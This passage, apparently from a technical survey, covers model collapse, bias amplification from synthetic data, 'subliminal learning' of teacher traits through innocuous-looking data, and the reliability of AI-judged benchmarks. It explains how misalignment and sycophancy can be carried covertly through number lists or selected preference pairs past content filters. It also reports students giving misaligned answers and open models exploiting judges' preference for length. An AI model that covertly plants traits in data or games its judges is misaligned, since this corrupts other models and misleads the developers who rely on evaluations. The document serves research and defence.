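By contrast, GPT-4o-mini recommended lower salaries for men and higher ones for women after training on a half-synthetic mixture. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that its earlier training for fairness made it overcorrect, though they didn't test this. They also tried three remedies, including a warning before each synthetic text that it might be biased, but none worked across all tasks and types of bias.

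The direction and size of the change therefore depend on the model and the training method. A developer can't predict the student's bias from the teacher's alone and has to test both models.

### Model collapse

Repeated training on model output can also cause *model collapse*, a progressive loss of quality and diversity as each generation learns from text produced by the one before. Rare features of the text disappear first. Suppose a model uses an expression in one answer out of 1,000. A sample of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of not containing it. A model that learns only from a sample without it will probably not use the expression, and neither will its successors.

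Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe the data for each round as a mixture:

data for round t = (1 − λ) × human data + λ × model output

In the reviewed theory, collapse is inevitable when λ is 1, meaning that no human text enters the loop. In the simplest case, the model eventually produces the same outcome forever. Sampling settings that favour the most probable words speed up the collapse by removing rare words from the next training set.

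The usual reply is that developers rarely train this way. Most student models start from a base model trained largely on human text and learn from a stronger teacher, not from a long series of their own earlier versions. Adding synthetic data to the original human data, rather than replacing it, keeps rare material available in every round. Filters can remove repetitive or faulty text. Using several teachers can fill some of the gaps each one leaves, although models from different companies often share the same errors, as Kohli found with AI judges. Xie and Hu conclude that keeping a high enough share of real data is critical to stability. The share needed depends on the task.

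Bias can grow before a model visibly collapses. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a small Qwen model on human biographies, then for five rounds on biographies it had completed itself. In the first round, a measure of the gap in how well the model identified men's and women's professions rose from 13.18 to 15.84, while the model's score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, barely moved. After five rounds, the gap was 19.38 and the MMLU score had fallen from 42.14 to 32.08.

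*Perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, improved throughout, from 16.07 to 10.55. But Proskurina and colleagues calculated it on each round's own training data, so the improvement may only mean that the text had become more predictable. Bias also didn't grow in every case. When the model wrote whole biographies from a few examples, the gap widened for two rounds and then shrank almost to its starting point. By then, the model scored no better than chance on MMLU.

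Restarting from a fresh copy in each round did not prevent the initial rise. With completed biographies, the gap rose to 17.51 in the first round, then fluctuated and ended at 17.92. This is consistent with Roe and colleagues' finding that supervised fine-tuning with restarts rarely makes a trait grow from one round to the next.

Measures that prevent collapse do not always prevent bias. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 on equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news articles, then repeatedly on the versions of those articles it generated. The share of right-leaning articles in its output rose from 53.7% after training on the real articles to a peak of 67.6% six rounds later. GPT-2 is a weak model, and the researchers always took its most probable continuation, which favours whatever is already common. One countermeasure stopped both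 collapse and the growth of bias in this experiment, but it failed to stop the bias when GPT-2 was first fine-tuned on centrist articles alone.

Li, Chen and colleagues also ran several rounds with Llama, using fresh real biographies for half of the data each time. The gap between the salaries Llama recommended for men and women still widened from round to round.

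## Traits passed on through data that does not mention them

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a student model can acquire its teacher's preference for owls by training on lists of random-looking numbers generated by the teacher. A careful reader could notice the slant in a biography or the overconfidence in an answer, but could not notice the preference for owls in these lists.

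### A love of cats in lists of numbers

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment, which has four steps:

1. The researchers give the teacher a *system prompt*, a standing instruction that comes before every conversation. In this case it is an instruction to love cats and think about them all the time.
2. They ask the teacher to continue sequences such as 378, 232, 489, 550 with more three-digit numbers.
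3. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. They fine-tune a student, which is a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student never sees the teacher's system prompt. They then ask it for its favourite animal.

The effect on a student model can be large. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model originally named a cat in 8% of its answers when asked about an animal it loves. Student models trained on 100,000 replies from a copy that favored cats named a cat in 42% of their answers.

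Students trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt did not develop the trait, so training on numbers is not enough to cause it. Cloud and colleagues also found that a student built on a different model from the teacher's did not learn the trait, so the numbers do not encode it in a form that any model can learn.

Cloud and colleagues found the same effect when the teacher got its trait from fine-tuning instead of a prompt, and when it wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers. The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but in an open Qwen model it appeared only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes.

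Students often acquire something cruder than the teacher's preference. Amjith and colleagues also trained students on numbers from a teacher that hated cats, and these students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, so they had learned the topic but not the teacher's dislike of it. The result was different for the colour crimson, which students called their favourite 65% of the time when their teacher loved it and 3% of the time when their teacher hated it.

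The trait that changes most in the student can also differ from the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026), a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". In 678 of 900 tests, some other answer gained more than the teacher's preferred answer. Anyone who checks a student only for the teacher's exact trait could easily miss what changed.

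Cloud and colleagues report that misaligned behaviour can pass to students in the same way as a harmless fondness for cats. A follow-up blog post, also titled *Subliminal Learning*, describes a test in which a biased teacher paraphrased examples from the Alpaca dataset. The student trained on the paraphrases gave misaligned answers 5.50% of the time. This set-up is closer to normal practice than number lists are, because developers often use models to rewrite existing data.

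### Why the starting weights matter

A short calculation shows why a student might move towards a teacher that began with the same weights. Suppose fine-tuning gave the teacher its trait by changing the shared starting weights by a small amount d. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J d, where the matrix J records how much each output changes when each weight changes. One small training step of size η, which brings the student's output on that input closer to the teacher's, changes the student's weights by:

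Δθ = η Jᵀ J d

The overlap between this change and the direction from the student to the teacher is:

d · Δθ = η ‖J d‖²

A square can't be negative, so the step moves the student towards the teacher or, at worst, neither towards nor away from it. This holds for any input, including a request for numbers.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and fine-tuning the teacher raised them by 0.3 and 0.1. If a number output is the sum of the weights, the teacher's output is 0.4 higher than the student's. A step with η = 0.1 raises both of the student's weights by 0.04. If raising the first weight also makes the model answer "cat" more often, the student now gives that answer more often, although it trained only on a number.

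A student can move closer to its teacher overall while some of its traits move the wrong way. If the teacher's first weight had fallen by 0.1 and its second had risen by 0.3, the same kind of step would still have raised both of the student's weights.

A student with different starting weights has a different J, and its outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons besides the trait. The overlap is then no longer a square and can be positive or negative. This fits Cloud and colleagues' failure to get transfer between different models and their finding that a single training step can be enough for transfer in small neural networks.

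The calculation doesn't cover a teacher whose trait comes from a system prompt, because such a teacher has the same weights as the student. For that case, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) prove in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that the teacher's actual system prompt is, on average, the best predictor of its replies among all possible system prompts. A student trained on the replies can therefore reduce its errors by behaving as if it had read the prompt. The proof assumes unlimited, unfiltered data, so it doesn't guarantee that a real student will learn to do this.

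### Which tokens carry the trait

Zur, Loftus and colleagues proposed an early explanation in *It's Owl in the Numbers*. They found that raising a model's probability of writing "owl" also raises its probability of writing some unrelated tokens, such as "087", which they call *entangled* tokens. A teacher with a preference for owls might write "087" slightly more often, and training on "087" might then make the student more likely to write "owl".

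Schrodi and colleagues (2026) trained students only on tokens that were not entangled with the trait. The students still picked up the trait, so entangled tokens can't be the only way it is passed on.

Schrodi and colleagues instead proposed *divergence tokens*, the rare positions at which teachers with different traits would write different tokens. For example, a cat-loving teacher and an owl-loving teacher might both continue a list with 412 and 533, but then the first might write 654 and the second 871. Only the third number helps distinguish the two teachers. When the researchers left divergence tokens out of the training loss, most of the transfer disappeared.

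Similar tests on other traits and data support this account. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* examines a teacher's preference for one answer letter in multiple-choice questions. Students picked up the preference in seven of eight models, though the shift ranged from under 0.2 to about 10 percentage points. In the one model studied in detail, masking the divergence tokens cut the shift to a quarter, which was within the noise. This bias matters for AI labelling because judges often choose between options marked A and B.

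Two teacher models in *Imprinting* (2026) wrote ordinary answers to tasks. One was more accepting of harm and the other avoided it, and the students trained on their answers differed in the same way. Only about 2% of positions in the answers were divergence tokens. Leaving them out of training removed much of the difference between the students but preserved their ability at the task.

Masking may be less effective on large datasets. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), the researchers masked the first token in each example at which the teacher differed from the original model:

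| Training examples | Strength of trait | Strength with masking | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 1.10 | 45% |
| 20,000 | 6.70 | 4.80 | 28% |
| 60,000 | 8.50 | 7.10 | 16% |

The part of the effect that remained after masking grew more than sixfold. Later divergence tokens in the same examples may explain some of it, because the mask covered only the first one.

### A direction added to the activations

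Divergence tokens show where the information lies in the data, but not what changes inside the student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) studied the models' *activations*, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to the activations to change a model's behaviour.

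They calculated the teacher's vector by subtracting its average activations under a neutral prompt from those under the cat-loving prompt. For the student's vector, they subtracted the original model's average activations from the fine-tuned student's. The two vectors became closely aligned during training. The researchers then added or removed each vector:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep the trait prompt but remove the teacher's vector while the teacher writes | Students acquire almost none of the trait |
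| Omit the trait prompt and add the teacher's vector while the teacher writes | Students acquire the trait |
| Reset the student's activations along its vector to their original values | More than half of the trait disappears |
| Add the student's vector to the original model | The model shows the trait without any training |

The account also predicts which traits will transfer. For each of 16 animals, Blank and colleagues measured how well the teacher's vector steered the original model and how strongly students acquired a preference for that animal. The correlation between the two measures was 0.75. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no steering effect, and students acquired none of these preferences.

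Resetting the student's vector left some of the trait in place, so a single direction is only part of the explanation. Hu and colleagues also found that a trait can fail to transfer because of how the student is trained. Two Llama models hardly changed under the standard method, even though the data carried the teacher's traits. They acquired the traits when the researchers either added 16 random tokens or emojis to the student's system prompt in both training and testing, or trained only the table that converts tokens into vectors.

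### The dispute over LoRA

Most of these experiments use *LoRA*, a cheap method of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. Each large weight matrix W₀ becomes:

W = W₀ + (α/r) B A

Here A and B are narrow matrices, α is a scaling constant, and the *rank* r sets how narrow the matrices are. For a 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix, LoRA at rank 8 trains 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

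Nief and colleagues varied the rank of the LoRA adapters and concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Both effects weakened at lower and higher ranks, and neither appeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

They also found that the effect depends heavily on the system prompt. They trained one student on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that told the student it was ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. When tested with Qwen's default prompt, it mentioned them in 0.9%. They trained and tested another student with the default prompt, and switching off its LoRA weights only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect.

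A later blog post, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, disputes the claim about LoRA. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, at every rank. With the best learning rate for each rank, the trait transferred well at low ranks. With 10,000 examples, it still failed to transfer at high ranks or with full fine-tuning, but it did transfer with more data. Full fine-tuning approached the LoRA results as the dataset grew towards a million examples.

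The extra examples had to be new. Forty passes over the same 10,000 examples had less effect than two passes over 25,800 different ones. The divergence-token account could explain this, because repeating an example adds no new divergence tokens. The account doesn't explain why low ranks need so much less data.

*Subliminal Steering* (2026) also reports transfer without LoRA, from a teacher that researchers biased with a steering vector instead of a prompt. LoRA is therefore not necessary, although it makes the effect much easier to produce with little data. A million examples is also a realistic amount for real training, since UltraChat is larger than that. However, UltraChat's teacher had no deliberately planted trait, and a mixed dataset from several teachers might not push a student consistently in any direction.

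Most of the accounts are compatible. Divergence tokens carry the information, training on them gives the student something like a steering vector, and the rank, learning rate and amount of data affect how easily this happens. The conflicts are about which conditions are necessary. Blank and colleagues found no transfer under full fine-tuning or with plain gradient descent, which lacks the separate step size for each weight that standard optimisers use. *Subliminal Steering* found that transfer required neither LoRA nor such an optimiser. Differences in how the researchers biased their teachers may explain the disagreement.

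### Transfer between different models

Using a teacher from a different model family than the student offers some protection. Blank and colleagues argue that a steering vector has some effects that are meaningful to any reader, such as more talk of cats, and others that are peculiar to one model, such as a slight change in its choice of numbers. A filter removes the first kind. When they steered an OLMo model towards a trait, it became worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen model with the same trait.

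This protection may be weaker for ordinary training data. Draganov and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that traits can pass between different models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. Hu and colleagues report, for example, that their data transmitted a change in sentiment towards political figures. Prose may carry traits between models because, unlike a list of numbers, it involves many small choices of wording that different models associate with the same attitude.

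Broad inputs also help traits pass from teacher to student when the two models match. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), random numbers and gibberish passed on a bias more effectively than medical text did. Instruction datasets such as UltraChat are broad by design, so a developer can't assume that using a teacher from a different model family will keep the teacher's traits out.

### Selecting preference pairs

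The teacher need not write anything at all. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, introduced *Logit-Linear Selection* (LLS), in which a prompted teacher only selects pairs from an existing preference dataset. The answers and the labels "chosen" and "rejected" stay as they were. Each pair gets a score for how much the trait prompt strengthens the teacher's existing preference:

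score = [log P(chosen | trait prompt) − log P(rejected | trait prompt)] − [log P(chosen) − log P(rejected)]

Suppose the teacher's log-probability for the chosen answer is normally 2.0 higher than for the rejected one. The pair scores 0.3 if the trait prompt increases this difference to 2.3, and −0.1 if the prompt reduces it to 1.9. The researchers keep the highest-scoring pairs and train a student on them with DPO.

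In one experiment, the teacher was prompted to answer in Spanish, and the original dataset contained no Spanish. A student trained on the selected pairs answered in Spanish without any such prompt. The method also produced the persona of an evil ruler and preferences for animals.

The explanation begins with an approximation. For a model's probability of giving response r to prompt p under system prompt s:

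log P(r | s, p) ≈ ψ(p, r) · φ(s)

ψ describes the prompt and response, and φ describes the system prompt, each as a list of perhaps 10,000 numbers. A trait corresponds to the direction φ(s) − φ(no system prompt). Most training pairs have nothing to do with cats or Spanish, but each has a slight positive or negative overlap with that direction. In a random sample, these overlaps largely cancel. LLS selects pairs with positive overlap, so their effects add up during training.

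Suppose the overlaps have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The total for 25,000 random pairs would typically be within about 160 of zero. If selection raises the average to 0.1, the expected total is 2,500. Someone who read a single pair would have almost no chance of spotting the difference.

Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, point out that this account predicts transfer between models if they represent prompts and responses in similar ways. Hu and colleagues provide evidence for this prediction. They had OLMo-2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, select 25,000 of the 740,000 pairs in the Tülu 2.5 preference data, once for sycophancy and once for misalignment. Compared with DPO on random pairs, DPO on the selected pairs increased the target trait in OLMo-2-1B and in four other models, including a Llama and a Qwen model. A small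 model from one developer can thus influence larger models from others just by choosing their training data.

### Ranking as a route for hidden traits

An AI labeller normally decides which answer in a pair is better, rather than which pairs to keep. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether that decision can also pass on a trait. A neutral Qwen student wrote five number sequences for each prompt. The researchers used another copy of the model as the judge and measured how much more probable each sequence became when the judge's prompt included a love of cats. They labelled the sequence with the largest increase as chosen and the one with the smallest as rejected.

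After DPO on these pairs, the student's preference for cats was 5.47 points higher than a control model's. When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected labels, it was 7.87 points lower than the control's. Both students trained on the same sequences, so the 13.34-point difference came entirely from the labels. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen or the rejected sequences alone was far less effective at passing on the trait, with a difference of 1.22 points.

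Picking a best and a worst answer from five has 20 possible outcomes, so each example can carry up to 4.3 bits, more than the one bit that Magistrali and colleagues describe. A judge that sees only two answers would have less room to pass on a trait.

The effect was weakest for pandas, and the clearest results required replacing the judge's original prompt with "Produce numbers". The researchers also ranked the sequences by the change in each sequence's probability, rather than by explicit verdicts from the judge.

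In both LLS and this experiment, the trait alone determined the selection. A normal AI judge ranks answers mostly by quality, so a hidden trait might affect the ranking only when answers are close in quality. The studies show that rankings can pass on a trait, but not how often this happens in practice. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the finding to a judge's numerical scores. In most of its persona experiments, two quantities measured before training predicted whether the student would move towards the judge's trait or away from it.

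*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) studies a setting closer to real training. Olmo 3 7B, an open model, becomes sycophantic during DPO on its published preference data. Six other methods that train on the contrast between good and bad examples made the model at least as sycophantic as DPO did.

Selecting pairs with LLS did not make students trained on this dataset meaningfully more sycophantic, although it did with the more varied pairs in Tülu 2.5. A dataset built in one uniform way may give LLS less variety to select from.

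These results weaken an apparent advantage of AI ranking, which is that the teacher doesn't write the text the student learns from. A judge's traits can still reach the student through its choice of winning answers, even when humans or the student wrote the answers. In *Constitutional AI*, the prompt that shapes the rankings is a published principle that is meant to influence the student. A stray instruction in a judge's prompt could influence the student in the same way without anyone intending it.

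### Filtering and detection

A content filter removes replies with faults visible in a single example, such as insults, false statements or mentions of the trait, but it can't remove a pattern that exists only across thousands of examples. The datasets in these experiments had already passed such filters, so passing a filter is little evidence that a dataset is free of hidden traits.

Searching the data for known patterns is unlikely to reveal these traits. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), teachers with similar traits, such as a love of lions and a love of tigers, need not produce similar numbers.

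Removing the training examples most likely to pass on a trait may not be enough to prevent it. In the Olmo 3 study, researchers ranked training pairs by their estimated contribution to sycophancy and removed up to 60,000 of the highest-ranked pairs. Sycophancy fell only slightly, although the same method worked well against other behaviours.

Hu and colleagues developed SALVE, a method for describing a hidden trait in words. It freezes the model, replaces the system prompt with 128 vectors, and tunes them until the model predicts the dataset as well as possible. SALVE then prompts the model to write out its system prompt. The model generates many candidate sentences, and SALVE keeps those that best predict the data.

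SALVE recovered 20 prompts from number lists written by teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and 18 of them named the right animal. One described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". Most standard prompt-search methods never found a prompt that named the right animal. SALVE also worked on data that had not changed the student model, so it can detect a trait that might emerge only under different training.

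On the LLS preference data, SALVE revealed the hidden sycophancy or misalignment for almost every student model in at least one of three attempts. It almost always recovered generic prompts from random pairs. But the researchers tested it only on datasets built to contain a trait, and some recovered prompts included invented material, such as a warning about carbs. A single prompt may also capture only the strongest effect in a mixed dataset.

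Developers can examine the student as well as the data. Amjith and colleagues compared students' weights before and after training to see which words the changes promoted. The comparison identified the trait of nearly every student they tested.

Sampling answers from the student is a less reliable way to detect a trait than measuring word probabilities directly. In one run described in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, the student almost never named cats during the first thousand training steps, even though the probability it gave to "cat" had been rising from the start. The usual sampling settings never select very unlikely words, so they hid the change. Developers can catch it earlier by measuring the probabilities with the same system prompt as in training and comparing them with those of a student trained on a neutral teacher's data.

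## What MT-Bench and other AI-judged benchmarks measure

To find out whether a student model has improved or has picked up its teacher's faults, developers often have another model grade the student's answers. Zephyr's developers did this with MT-Bench and AlpacaEval.

### Eighty questions and 160 grades

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, introduced MT-Bench because tests such as MMLU could not reliably distinguish a chat model from its base model. They wrote 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and divided them equally among eight categories: writing, role-play, information extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. One question asks the model to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then to rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. Another gives the function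 f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2), which is 0, then asks where f(x) equals 0, so a model that answers the first part correctly has already found the only real solution to the second.

GPT-4 writes a short explanation and grades each of the two turns from 1 to 10. The MT-Bench score is the average of the 160 grades. The grading prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and each grade covers all six. Longer answers tend to do better on depth and detail.

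### Agreement with 58 human raters

To validate the method, six models answered the questions, from the base model LLaMA-13B up to GPT-4. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged the pairs in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if its verdict changed. They also turned its single grades into comparisons. These are the results for the first turn:

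| Who agrees with whom | Ties counted | Ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 comparing two answers, and a person | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4 grading each answer alone, and a person | 60% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| Guessing | 33% | 50% |

The figures people usually quote, 85% agreement between GPT-4 and people and 81% among people, exclude ties. Excluding ties removed 36% of the votes for GPT-4's pairwise comparisons and 42% for its single grades, and these were probably the hardest cases. With ties included, GPT-4's single grades, which MT-Bench scores are based on, agreed with people slightly less often than people agreed with each other.

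GPT-4 also matched the majority of human votes 85% of the time, while individual people matched it 90% of the time. The 90% figure is probably too high, because a person's own vote seems to count towards the majority. Each pair of answers also received only about 1.6 votes on average, so many of the majorities must have been one person's opinion.

Newer judges agree with MT-Bench's human votes about as often as older ones do. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on those votes and found agreement of 79% to 85% with ties excluded. GPT-4o reached 83.2% and the much newer GPT-5.4 reached 83.6%. On JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, κ was 0.31 for GPT-4o, 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. Judges have clearly improved, but their agreement with MT-Bench's votes has barely risen, probably because the people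 who cast those votes often disagreed with each other.

Norman and colleagues report κ values of only 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench and attribute the gap between these and the raw agreement rates to chance agreement, but more than half of the gap seems to come from ties. If guessing would score 50%, an agreement of 85% gives a κ of 0.70. With three possible verdicts, a κ of 0.48 corresponds to about 65% raw agreement, close to the 66% that Zheng's team found with ties counted.

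### Why close models are harder to judge

Agreement also varied widely around the average. When two models had similar win rates, GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time, even with ties excluded. When one model was much better, agreement approached 100%. Any test set that includes LLaMA-13B, which had no training in conversation, will contain many easy comparisons, and these raise the average.

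Developers more often need to compare two versions of the same model. Suppose the new version gives the better answer 55% of the time, and the judge picks the better answer 70% of the time. The measured win rate is 0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.3, or 52%. The margin above 50% has shrunk from five points to two, so detecting it takes about six times as many comparisons. A judge's slight preference for longer answers could easily produce a two-point margin by itself.

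### Order, padding and wrong sums

Zheng's team tested the judges for several faults, including sensitivity to answer order. They had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice, asked each judge which answer was better, then swapped the order and asked again. GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases, favoured whichever answer came first in 30%, and favoured whichever came second in 5%. GPT-3.5 was consistent in 46% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%.

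This was a hard test, since two answers from the same model are often about equally good. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with LLaMA-13B, it gave the same verdict in both orders 98.8% of the time. In another breakdown, by subject, GPT-4 was consistent on 86% of mathematics and coding questions but on only 36% of humanities questions. MT-Bench grades answers one at a time, so order cannot affect its scores, but it can affect AlpacaEval's win rates and the labels in preference pairs.

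To test for bias toward longer answers, the researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the reworded list before the original. GPT-4 rated the padded answer higher in two of the 23 cases (8.7%), while GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each did so in 91.3%. Plain repetition is easy to detect, though, and a judge model that detects it may still rate longer answers higher when the padding is subtler.

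GPT-4's marking of mathematics was worse. It judged answers to ten questions, with the answers shown in both orders, and accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials. One question was about the total cost of some books, which is $280. GPT-4 got this right when asked directly. As a judge, it was given answers of $115 and $295. It correctly worked out that the books cost $100, $90 and $90, but then wrote that these add up to $295.

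Telling GPT-4 to solve the problem before judging cut the failures to 6 of 20, but it often still copied a mistake from the answers it was judging. Having GPT-4 solve the problem separately and then showing it that solution as a reference worked best, leaving 3 failures. MT-Bench supplies reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding, but they can't help much with problems that the model writing them gets wrong.

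### A good score from 3,000 conversations

The same paper contains a small experiment on what an MT-Bench score can miss. Zheng's team trained versions of Vicuna on ShareGPT conversations and tested them on both MT-Bench and MMLU:

| Model | MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, base model | 2.74 | 35.2 |
| LLaMA-13B, base model | 2.61 | 47.0 |
| Vicuna-7B, 3,000 selected conversations | 5.95 | 37.3 |
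| Vicuna-7B, all the conversations | 6.00 | 47.1 |

The model trained on the 3,000 conversations scored within 0.05 of the model trained on the full dataset on MT-Bench, but almost ten points lower on MMLU. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a small set of good conversations can quickly teach a style that GPT-4 prefers, without adding much knowledge. MT-Bench scores also did not reflect the difference in knowledge between the base models, because neither could hold a conversation. LLaMA-13B scored far higher than LLaMA-7B on MMLU but slightly lower on MT-Bench.

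Style may not be the whole explanation. The researchers chose the 3,000 conversations from those with at least three turns by GPT-4, so the small dataset may have had better answers, and a judge may also favour models trained on its own writing. The large rise in MMLU with more data is also surprising, since Gudibande and colleagues found that imitating ChatGPT did not improve a model's knowledge. Whatever the explanation, one could not tell from the MT-Bench scores that the models differed on MMLU. Zheng's team recommends using MT-Bench alongside tests of knowledge and ability.

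### AlpacaEval's correction for length

GPT-4 judges on AlpacaEval strongly preferred longer answers. The benchmark's later version uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the judge and the baseline that other models are compared with. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer with as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they asked it to be concise, the win rate fell to 22.9%.

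Like Lee and colleagues' length adjustment, their correction uses a logistic regression to estimate the win rate at equal length. The regression has three terms:

P(model wins) = σ(a + b × tanh(L) + c × d)

Here a is the model's general quality compared with the baseline, and L is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by the standard deviation of such differences. The tanh function flattens out, so additional length has less and less effect. The number d is the difficulty of the prompt, which is the same for all models, and c is how strongly difficulty affects this model. After fitting the formula to the judge's verdicts, the researchers set L to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all the prompts.

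Suppose a model has a = −0.4 and b = 0.8, and the prompt's difficulty has no effect. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76, or about 0.61. Adding a gives 0.21, which corresponds to a 55% chance of winning. Without the length term, the chance is 40%, so the worse answer is likely to win because it is longer.

With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% for concise answers to 51.6% for wordy ones. The ranking of models also moved closer to the one from Chatbot Arena, a website where users chat with two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The rank correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

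The largest drops in rank were among open models that had gone through preference training. Proprietary models, which often wrote shorter answers, generally rose. Dubois and colleagues say this fits the idea that open models had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers. Student models trained on AI preferences are particularly at risk of this, because their answers can grow longer during training.

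The correction deals only with length. Uninformative answers have also scored highly on AI-judged benchmarks, so a high score alone does not prove that a model is useful.

### Arena-Hard and the trouble with rank correlations

A benchmark can get a high correlation just by placing weak, average and strong models in the right groups. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures *separability*, the share of model pairs whose scores' 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. For 20 leading models of the time, MT-Bench's ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with Chatbot Arena's, but MT-Bench could confidently tell apart only 43 of the 190 possible pairs, a separability of 22.6%.

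Their own benchmark, Arena-Hard, separated 166 of the pairs (87.4%), while length-controlled AlpacaEval separated 158. Arena-Hard's result is largely due to its prompts. The researchers grouped 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena into 4,000 topics, and GPT-4 Turbo counted how many of seven qualities each prompt had, such as being specific or requiring expert knowledge. The researchers took the final 500 prompts from topics with high scores. These prompts lean towards technical problems and include no multi-turn conversations, so Arena-Hard tests a narrower range of uses than MT-Bench, though it separates models more precisely.

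For each prompt, the judge first writes its own answer, then compares the model's answer with one from an early version of GPT-4. It makes the comparison twice, swapping the order of the two answers, and gives its preference on a five-point scale, so a heavy loss counts more than a narrow one. Evaluating a model took 1,000 judgments and cost about $20.

Li and colleagues later extended AlpacaEval's idea by correcting for headings, bold text and lists as well as length. When they applied the same correction to human votes, the two rankings had a correlation of 98.6%. They also tried to raise the score of Llama 3.1 70B by changing its instructions:

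| Instruction to the model | Score | Score corrected for style |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Give more detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Use more formatting | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Use no formatting | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Asking the model for more detail raised its uncorrected score by nine points but did not raise its corrected score. The correction may go too far, though, because extra formatting hardly changed the uncorrected score but lowered the corrected one by almost seven points.

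### Whether MT-Bench still separates models

GPT-4 scored 8.99 on MT-Bench in 2023, which left later models only one point to gain. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, estimated how large a difference between two scores has to be before it means anything. He collected 350,000 judgments of 42 systems (14 models, each with three different prompts) on questions from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval and on a set of his own. Leaving out random variation between repeated runs, the error in comparing two systems is:

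error variance = V_q / n_q + V_j / n_j + V_qj / (n_q × n_j)

V_q measures how much a system's relative score changes from question to question, and V_j how much it changes from judge to judge. V_qj measures changes that depend on the particular combination of question and judge. n_q is the number of questions, and n_j is the number of judges.

Adding questions shrinks the V_q and V_qj terms but not the V_j term. Anand's figures for MT-Bench imply that V_q is 0.29, V_qj is 0.27 and V_j is about 0.03. With 80 questions and one judge, the V_q and V_qj terms each fall below 0.004, while the V_j term stays at about 0.03 and makes up about three-quarters of the total error. The smallest detectable difference is then about 1.0 point on MT-Bench's scale, and an unlimited number of questions would reduce it only to about 0.85.

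Anand found 17 improvements on MT-Bench in published papers, with a median of about 0.3 points, and all were too small to detect by this standard. The 0.36 points that DPO added in Zephyr's ablation were also too small to detect. Even a perfect score would be barely distinguishable from GPT-4's 2023 score.

This standard is strict because a result meets it only if a different judge would confirm it. A 0.3-point improvement may be repeatable with GPT-4 as the judge but disappear with another model. Anand's panel of nine judges also included a deliberately weak model and an outdated one. The six current judges alone agreed much more closely about which systems were better, though MT-Bench remained the least reliable of the four sets of questions.

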